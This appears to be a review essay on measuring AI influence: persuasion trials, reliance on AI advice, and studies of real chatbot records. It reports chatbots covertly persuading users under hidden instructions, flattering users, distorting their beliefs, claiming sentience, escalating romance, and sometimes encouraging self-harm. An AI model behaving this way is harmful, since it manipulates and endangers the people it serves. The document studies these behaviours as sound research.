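The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and three further measures of behaviour. People could donate part of a bonus of 50p to £4 to the organization, click the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for it and, at the end, switch the money to another charity. Before and after the conversation, the researchers also asked people about their support for the petition and the organization.

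The conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Donations rose by 8p on average, and people were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money with the original organization. They also clicked 2.3 more times, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

A second experiment in March 2026, with 9,950 participants, found an even larger effect on signing, of 19.7 points. The effect on support for the petition was fairly small, at 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary).

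These averages show that the models changed both opinions and actions. Researchers could measure opinion alone, which is easier to measure, and infer action from it if the conversations that changed opinion most also changed action most. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of persuasive conversation, giving 15 conditions. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated one effect on support for the petition and one on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

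Fifteen conditions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes a relationship harder to detect. So although no link has been found, the correlations alone don't show that none exists.

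Individual strategies also affected opinions and behaviour differently. In the first experiment, instructing a model to give facts about the issue changed support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but won about as many signatures. In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. Helping people plan exactly when and how to act did better on signing, at 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best. Participants' reports of how much they had learned closely tracked the change in opinion across conditions, but not the change in behaviour.

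One explanation is that the chatbot changed the opinions of some people and the behaviour of others. Opinions shifted mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while behaviour shifted mainly among those who did. Someone who already strongly opposes keeping sows in cages can't agree much more, but may never have signed anything. An opinion scale would show no effect on this person, even if the chatbot got them to sign.

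A developer who used opinion change to find the riskiest instructions would therefore have picked the factual approach and underrated the instructions that won more signatures. The choice of participants also matters. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues had every model argue against the participant's existing view, which is a sensible way to study changes of mind but leaves out the supporters a campaign would most want to mobilize.

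Opinion measures can still be informative about large differences. The AI models that beat professional canvassers at changing opinions also beat them at raising money. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p and one with a canvasser by 7p. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

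Signing a petition and giving away a few pence are themselves proxies. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that both require little of people compared with, say, getting vaccinated, and their results don't show whether a chatbot could persuade people to do that.

### When nobody has to listen

In all these trials, researchers paid people to take part, chose the topic, told the model to persuade and usually measured the effect of one short conversation. Telling the model to persuade is reasonable for studying a campaign or a company with an agenda, but it reveals less about a chatbot that nobody has told to persuade, which Fang and colleagues examined in their four-week trial of ChatGPT. The other features could distort the result in either direction. Paid participants may give a chatbot attention it would not otherwise get, while a single chat with an unfamiliar model could underestimate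 a trusted assistant's influence over months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by building their own chatbot. After 3,160 American voters had used it for about a month, the researchers gave some of them a version with hidden instructions. For eight weeks, this version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

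The hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts would mean swings of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point swing is too small to distinguish from zero. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of users in that group never saw a mention, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through to create more openings. The rarity of mentions doesn't explain the whole gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter the argument was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a full discussion. Users also rated the altered chatbot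 as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The large effects in survey trials therefore apply to people who are already in a persuasive conversation. To estimate influence in ordinary use, researchers also need to know how often such conversations occur, which requires records of what people talk about with AI systems.

The field experiment also has limits. Velez and colleagues still paid people to hold ten conversations a week and warned them at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. They studied only one issue, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to change, so a hidden campaign on abortion or immigration might achieve even less. But their chatbot raised the subject at most once per conversation. A company that pushed harder, or trained a model specifically to persuade, might have a larger effect, though users would be more likely to notice.

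## Measuring how far people follow an AI's advice

When an AI system gives specific advice, such as a diagnosis or a price estimate, researchers can check directly whether people follow it. In the usual procedure, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies of AI advice reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this procedure. The person's first answer serves as the estimate of what they would have thought without the advice, which a persuasion trial needs a control group to provide.

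The simplest measure is how often people's final answers match the AI's, regardless of their first answers. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a poor measure of influence, because people often agree with advice that matches what they already thought. A radiologist who spots an obvious fracture will agree with a competent AI, but would have made the same diagnosis without it.

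### Four measures

The agreement rate uses final answers alone:

agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions

The switch fraction covers only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

switch fraction = answers changed to match the AI's ÷ initial disagreements

For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moved towards the AI:

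weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a buyer values a house at £300,000, the AI estimates £400,000 and the buyer settles on £325,000, the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if the buyer had kept their first estimate and 1 if they had adopted the AI's. The measure becomes erratic when the AI's estimate is very close to the buyer's first one, because the buyer's change is divided by the tiny gap between the two.

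None of these measures shows whether following the advice was wise. Appropriate reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and its simplest score is:

appropriate reliance = (good advice accepted + bad advice rejected) ÷ all decisions

Only appropriate reliance needs a known correct answer. Researchers can calculate the agreement rate and the switch fraction even when nobody can prove which answer is right, as in deciding whom to hire. They can also calculate the weight of advice without a known correct answer, as long as the question is numerical.

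On yes-or-no questions, this simple score equals the accuracy of the final answers, since anyone who accepts good advice or rejects bad advice ends up right. A doctor who ignores the AI and gets 90% of cases right scores 90%. When the AI is usually right, people can also raise their score by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the score rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants received more detailed advice with explanations. It rose because they followed the AI more often, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

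Some researchers therefore use two narrower scores, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half the studies. One is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's correct answer after first answering wrong. The other is the share in which they kept their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Both scores leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because that agreement doesn't show that the person followed the advice.

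### Two sets of 100 decisions

Suppose a radiologist checks 100 X-rays for fractures, and a dermatologist diagnoses 100 unusual rashes, each of which could be any of dozens of conditions. For each case, they give a first answer, see an AI's answer, and then give a final answer. They change an answer only to adopt the AI's.

| | Radiologist | Dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matches the AI's | 90 | 5 |
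| First answer differs from the AI's | 10 | 95 |
| Answers changed to the AI's | 1 | 38 |
| Agreement rate | 91% | 43% |
| Switch fraction | 10% | 40% |

The radiologist agrees with the AI more than twice as often as the dermatologist does, but the AI changed only one of the radiologist's diagnoses, compared with 38 of the dermatologist's. The radiologist's agreement is high because the task is easy and both the radiologist and the AI usually get it right.

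The switch fraction can also mislead. If the radiologist had disagreed with the AI only once and then adopted its diagnosis, the switch fraction would be 100%, even though the AI had again changed just one diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues divide the number of switches by the total number of recommendations and call the result "deference strength". It is 1% for the radiologist and 38% for the dermatologist.

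These figures would be the same whether the AI helped or did harm. If the dermatologist's first diagnosis had been correct in 28 of the 38 changed cases, the AI's influence would have been harmful, and we could detect this only with a measure that uses the correct diagnoses.

### Four studies of doctors

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the participants they list for each study add up to 314. The clinicians looked for bowel disease in endoscopy videos, classified heartbeat patterns on ECGs, looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, or judged knee injuries on MRI scans. They always gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. The AI's accuracy was between 70% and 80%, and in three of the studies the researchers had simulated its advice.

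Besides deference strength, the researchers calculated an "influence index". This is clinicians' agreement with the AI after the advice minus their agreement before it, with both corrected for chance agreement. An index of 0 means the advice brought clinicians no closer to the AI overall.

They also measured two opposite biases as odds ratios. Self-anchoring bias compares how often clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with how often they accepted the correction. Automation bias compares how often clinicians gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one with how often they kept the correct answer. For both, a score above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response.

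| Study | Clinicians | Agreement rate | Deference strength | Influence index | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| ECG | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| X-ray | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| MRI | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | 6.94 |

Agreement with the AI was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, but clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 19% of the X-ray decisions and only 3% of the MRI decisions. After the advice, the odds of a correct answer doubled in the X-ray study but rose by only 6% in the MRI study. Agreement was highest in endoscopy, mostly because the clinicians and the AI had given the same answer before the clinicians saw the advice.

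The main bias was stubbornness. The MRI readers kept wrong answers far more often than they let the AI correct them, and the endoscopists did so to a lesser degree. Automation bias was below 1 in all four studies. Campagner and colleagues call the ECG figure of 0.30 particularly high, but it doesn't indicate a bias by their own threshold. When the AI gave only a diagnosis, novices switched to it in 25% of ECG decisions and experts in 6%.

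The contrast between agreement and influence is convincing, but the exact figures are less so. A sample of seven orthopaedists and 12 images is too small to establish how much AI influences the reading of X-rays in general. The overall MRI index of zero is also hard to reconcile with the subgroup scores, which were all small but positive (0.03 to 0.18). And the researchers compared many measures across many subgroups without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

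Their version of appropriate reliance also has a flaw in how it treats cases where a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, which count as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A clinician who was already certain can't become more so, and loses credit for a correct diagnosis. The MRI readers were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been right from the start in about 63% of cases. This flaw may partly explain why the MRI study scored only 0.28 on appropriate reliance, against 0.46 to 0.52 in the others.

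### When persuasion and reliance come apart

The petition experiments suggested that an AI can change what people think without changing what they decide. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured both in one experiment with 407 UK participants.

Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, participants answered both questions again.

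The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments but presented them in four ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis in the warm version, and it either did or didn't explain its points using the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion as the fall in confidence in the experts, and reliance as the "switch fraction", the share of people who first approved the budget and then rejected it.

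| Assistant | Fall in confidence (points) | Switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalized | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, personalized | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not personalized | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, personalized | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and personalization each significantly reduced persuasion when used alone, but not when combined. Neither had a detectable effect on reliance. Overall, 166 of the 291 people who had approved the budget later rejected it. Comparing the four designs by persuasion alone would suggest that the plain assistant had much more influence than the warm one, although people switched about equally often with both.

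However, the experiment doesn't show that the designs are equally influential. Only about 70 people per group had approved the budget at first, so by a standard approximation, the 6-percentage-point gap in switching between the two neutral assistants is compatible with a true difference of about −10 to 22 percentage points. A yes-or-no decision is also a less sensitive measure than a 100-point scale, since someone's confidence can fall a long way before they change their vote.

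Every participant talked to an assistant, so some may have switched simply because the researchers asked them to think again. Since the scenario had no correct answer, Yazan and colleagues could measure reliance but not whether it was appropriate.

### When there is no first answer

Outside experiments, people rarely write down their own answer before consulting an AI. Without a first answer, researchers can't calculate a switch fraction or a weight of advice, but they can compare people who saw the advice with people who didn't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this comparison to estimate acceptance. For each case, it divides the change in people's decisions by the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI and so could have switched to its answer.

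*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison in an experiment with 228 critical care physicians. Each physician treated up to six difficult fictional patients, with AI advice on all but one. When the AI recommended a single treatment, physicians chose it in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice. Agreement was low, but the advice more than tripled how often physicians chose the recommended treatment. Applying the method from *Beyond AI advice* to these averages gives an acceptance rate of about 20%, an increase of 18.8 percentage points out of a possible 92.

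A measure that only records whether people accept or reject advice would count a choice close to the recommended one as a rejection, although the advice may have prompted it. The physicians chose from a grid of treatments that combined different amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. When the recommendation was poor, they picked a treatment next to the recommended one in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, though this increase was not statistically significant. These neighbouring choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

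A control group also stops researchers from mistaking approval for influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated the AI's advice above a human's, but neither kind of advice changed their behaviour in a task with a financial incentive.

### When the first answer changes the second

Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice can affect how much they follow it. A doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may want to defend it, or may examine the advice more critically after working through the case alone. Either way, the experiment would underestimate the AI's influence on doctors who see its answer straight away. All four studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed used this procedure, so it may have produced some of the stubbornness they found.

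*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern in online shopping. People agreed more with an AI summary when it came before customer reviews, and a summary shown after the reviews often did not change their opinions. The participants had read other people's opinions rather than committing to their own, so this is only indirect evidence about first answers.

The opposite error is possible too, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at a problem twice. In the X-ray study, clinicians changed 24% of their answers but only 19% to match the AI's. Researchers could separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the advice by having one randomly chosen group reconsider without advice and another see the advice immediately.

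### When the advice is spread over a conversation

It is often harder to measure whether a user followed a chatbot's advice than whether a doctor accepted an AI's diagnosis, because the diagnosis is a single recommendation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a chatbot may argue for both options, or recommend one while giving reasons that the user finds more convincing than the conclusion. If a user accepts the argument but not the recommendation, it is unclear whether they relied on the chatbot. The user may also adopt a suggestion in the second message, revise it in the fifth and forget that it came from the chatbot.

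Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the chatbot's output the user adopts at each turn. For written work, researchers could count the edits between the user's draft and the final text, or compare the meaning of individual sentences. They could also plant errors and see whether users check them. For personal questions with no correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking later whether the user achieved their goal.

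Such measures would record more than a yes or no, but they can have the same problem as the agreement rate. A user may copy a sentence they would have written anyway, or adopt an idea and put it entirely in their own words. Researchers can still ask for the user's view before and after the whole conversation, as persuasion trials do. This estimates the total change but doesn't show which part of the conversation caused it. Also, someone who opens a chat to work out what they think may have no initial view to report.

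## Measuring influence from records of real use

Chatbot companies hold records of what people write when no researcher has recruited them, paid them or chosen the topic. These records show how often a subject such as politics or loneliness comes up in ordinary use. They can also cover the same person's use for months, longer than most experiments last.

Records of real use are most valuable for studying rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In a trial with 1,000 participants, researchers would expect to see fewer than one such person a week, and they could hardly recruit people in crisis to increase that number. Among all ChatGPT users, the same rate amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

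### How OpenAI studied emotional use

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it worked with MIT in late 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In the study that followed, Phang and colleagues used 25 automated classifiers, each a question that a language model answers about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot calls the user "honey" or "sweetie".

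Five broad classifiers check conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem problems, problematic use and dependence. If one of them detects any, the program runs related, narrower classifiers, such as one for whether the user is seeking support. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations have little emotional content. But the narrower classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones miss.

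The researchers analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and stored only the classifiers' outputs. They compared a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's live speech feature, with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Because both groups used voice, the results may not hold for people who only type.

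Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average would hide this pattern. If 90 of 100 users never show signs of dependence and the other ten show them in half their conversations, the average rate is 5%, even though no user has that rate.

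The researchers checked the classifiers against a pop-up survey, linking its 4,076 replies to the respondents' accounts. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations for the comparison, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to set off the classifiers more often. This supports the classifiers' validity, although people who answer a pop-up may not be typical.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users for three months and fitted a line to each person's daily share of conversations that showed signs of emotion. Most lines were flat or falling, but some rose. The records couldn't show whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives caused the increase, which is one reason the team also ran a randomized trial.

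### From small rates to large numbers

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimated rates for ChatGPT as a whole. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that the service had more than 800 million weekly users. Multiplying the rates by 800 million gives the numbers of people in the table.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
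|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The yearly total also can't be calculated from the weekly figures. For heightened attachment, it could range from 1.2 million people, if the same people showed it every week, to about 62 million, if different people did each week.

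These are counts of people who show a sign, whatever its cause. Many may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have felt better afterwards.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who show a behaviour and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Researchers run it on a million users, of whom 0.15% show the behaviour.

| | Show the behaviour | Don't show it | Total |
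|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |

The classifier is right about 99% of users, yet 88% of its alarms are false. The group without the behaviour is so large that 1% of it far outnumbers all the real cases. In general:

share of alarms that are correct = (true rate × share of real cases caught) ÷ (true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

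Anyone who reported the share of flagged users as the true rate would give 1.13%, more than seven times too high. Researchers who know the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives 0.15% again. But if the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of only 0.04%, and the estimate of 0.15% would be about four times too high.

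OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures, and that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. Its post doesn't give the error rates of its detectors, so outsiders can't correct the figures for false alarms and missed cases.

Researchers can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold and reading whatever the classifier flags. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did both in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which analyzed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a category, and only scores of 9 or 10 counted for the most sensitive categories. The model flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, and two of the researchers confirmed 69. They also confirmed 82 of the 133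 messages flagged for violent thoughts.

Twelve false alarms for suicidal thoughts in logs of that size is a far lower rate than the 1% in the example, but a strict threshold also misses more real cases. Moore and colleagues read every message flagged in these two categories but only a small sample of the rest, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

False alarms also build up in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and a single flag marks the whole conversation, it will wrongly mark about 18% of 200-message conversations. Heavy users could then look more dependent simply because they write more. Phang and colleagues recognized this bias in classifiers that check each message separately. For the platform data, they had the model assess each conversation as a whole.

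### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

A user can be influenced without showing any emotion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for conversations in which Claude might disempower people, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs above conservation. It could also draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their view.

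A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe. Letting a minor factual error pass counts as mild, and confirming a delusion as severe. They checked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and described the behaviour it found. A program then grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could study common patterns without reading users' chats.

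They applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, which would be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

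Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending Claude's words to a partner or relative, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me". Such cases are better evidence of influence than OpenAI's rates because the users themselves describe what they did and connect it to the chatbot. The figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

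Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of the validation cases. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated severe still counts as agreement. If moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, a few such mistakes could greatly inflate the severe rate. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

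The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment became more common over the period, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction could therefore miss the problem or make it worse. But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users or in who chose to leave ratings.

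A narrower study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), sampled a million conversations and found that about 6% of users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Records of real use can therefore be used to test models realistically, even when they can't show what happened to the user.

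### Logs from people who came to harm

A random sample of conversations contains few severe cases and usually only part of each person's history. Moore and colleagues instead started with people who reported harm, many of them from a support group, and obtained their chat logs, some of which contained tens of thousands of messages. They defined 28 behaviours and used a language model to look for them in the logs.

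The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

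Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. Moore and colleagues had no logs from heavy users who weren't harmed, so they couldn't tell which of these patterns are specific to delusional conversations. They also couldn't estimate how common such cases are from 19 volunteers.

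The language model agreed with the researchers' majority verdict (kappa 0.57) almost as well as the researchers agreed with one another (0.61). But agreement varied widely between behaviours. When judging whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the model had a kappa of 0.08, barely better than chance.

Outside researchers have also studied companion apps, where emotional use is the main purpose. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm in 10.5%, or 12 conversations. They excluded role-play because a character's declaration of love may not reflect the user's own feelings.

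The 63.2% and OpenAI's 0.15% can both be correct because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues counted a wide range of behaviours among users of companion apps and calculated the share of conversations that contained them. OpenAI looked for stronger signs among all ChatGPT users and calculated the share of people who showed them each week.

Rates that look alike can mislead. Confirmed suicidal messages made up about 0.02% of all messages in Moore and colleagues' logs, less than OpenAI's 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole, even though the logs came from people who had reported serious harm. Moore and colleagues used a strict threshold, whereas OpenAI's figure includes implicit signs. People who write thousands of messages on other subjects also lower the rate.

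### What happens outside the chat

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead, or what they did afterwards. It suggests interviewing users after they receive advice. Interviews would show what people did, but users would still have to guess what they would have done without Claude.

A comparison group can reveal effects that don't show up in the conversation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Of all participants, 84.4% used AI mainly for productivity, and some of them asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. A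 classifier for emotional language would not flag a request to fix a spreadsheet, even if the user would otherwise have asked a colleague.

Companies could combine the two methods by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot and comparing their records over several months. This would provide a comparison group and enough people to detect rare events. But Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, though randomly assigning versions to those who agree would still allow a fair comparison.

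### Who can see the records

Independent researchers can't easily check the companies' figures, because the conversations are private. People discuss illnesses, affairs and crimes with chatbots, often without expecting anyone else to read what they write. Automated analysis protects their privacy to some extent, but somebody has to read at least a sample of the conversations to find out whether the classifiers work.

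People at OpenAI or working for it read some chats. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read users' prompts to improve the company's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If most alarms are false, checking them all means more work for such a team and less privacy for users who were never at risk.

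Users can also donate their own records. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used the histories of 300 people who had obtained copies through their rights under European data protection law. Donation gives outside researchers access without the company's cooperation, but many people decline or drop out. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on an earlier study in which only 767 of 2,884 participants finished and donated their ChatGPT history. People with the most embarrassing or distressing conversations may be the least willing to share them. Donated histories can also be short. Among Nguyen and colleagues' participants whose records had usable dates, half had histories covering a few hours or less.

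Companies decide which results to publish. They sometimes release unflattering ones, as Anthropic did when it reported that users liked potentially disempowering conversations. But the figures in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) became public only because an employee gave them to The New York Times. According to the internal OpenAI document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers also warned that the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

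By contrast, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier published research on 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that anyone hid the truth, because they use different units and categories, and people's habits may have changed. Outsiders would need the definitions and underlying data to work out how much of the difference is real.

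They also can't tell whether OpenAI's rates of distress and attachment have risen or fallen. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful incidents with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The records would include borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs. Removing names may not protect people, though, because months of conversation about someone's job, family and illness can identify them.

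## Which kinds of influence can be measured at all

Experiments, advice studies and usage records only help if researchers can turn the influence they care about into a meaningful score. To do that, they need an agreed definition of the construct and observable signs of it. The scores must also be reliable, differ from scores for similar constructs, and be linked to something that matters outside the test, such as sleep, work or friendships.

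Some measures do not meet the first condition. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks, 21.7% of which had no definition of what they were supposed to measure.

### Opinion, loneliness and contact with other people

Stated opinion meets most of the conditions. Few researchers dispute what answers on a persuasion trial's agreement scale represent. The main weakness is the uncertain link between those answers and anything outside the survey, because the conversations that change opinions most aren't reliably the ones that change behaviour.

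Psychologists have measured loneliness by questionnaire since the 1970s, when researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles developed a scale that is still widely used. Fang and colleagues used a version with eight statements, such as "I lack companionship". Participants who were lonelier than others at the start of their trial were usually still lonelier than the others at the end, which suggests that the answers reflect something more stable than a passing mood.

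But the scale dates from before people could get companionship from software. Another of its statements is "There is no one I can turn to." A man who now confides in a chatbot every night might stop agreeing with that statement, and his loneliness score would fall even if he never saw anybody. Some researchers would say the chatbot had relieved his loneliness and others that it had hidden the problem, but they couldn't tell from the score which view was right.

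Contact with other people is worth measuring in its own right. Fang and colleagues used the Lubben Social Network Scale, which counts the relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Its questions are more factual than questions about feelings, though people still answer from memory. The main weakness is that the scale counts people and not time, so a woman who used to phone her sister every evening and now phones once a month would give the same answer.

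### Where the dependence questionnaires came from

All four of the main questionnaires in the trial drew on research about something other than chatbots.

| Construct | Origin of the questionnaire | Average at first measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Studies of loneliness in general | 2.22 (range 1–4) |
| Contact with people | Studies of isolation in older people | 3.23 (range 0–5) |
| Emotional dependence | Studies of dependence on other people | 1.45 (range 1–5) |
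| Problematic use | Criteria for internet gaming disorder | 1.20 (range given as both 1–4 and 1–5) |

The emotional dependence questions come from the Affective Dependence Scale, which Spanish psychologists wrote for relationships between people. Replacing the partner with a chatbot changes what the questions mean. Most people know how separation from a partner feels, because a partner can go away, ignore a message or leave for good. But a chatbot is almost always available, so many users have never been without it long enough to know whether they would miss it.

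People can depend on a chatbot emotionally or as a practical tool. A programmer with a deadline may be distressed by an outage without feeling any affection for the chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that questionnaires based on addiction symptoms, such as craving and withdrawal, may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. Other questionnaires cover emotional attachment but not signs of dependence.

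*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) suggests a way to distinguish reliance on an assistant's abilities from attachment to its character. An equally capable replacement should satisfy a programmer who relies on those abilities, but someone attached to a familiar character may still feel the loss. Researchers could therefore swap the assistant for an unfamiliar one with the same abilities and see who remains upset.

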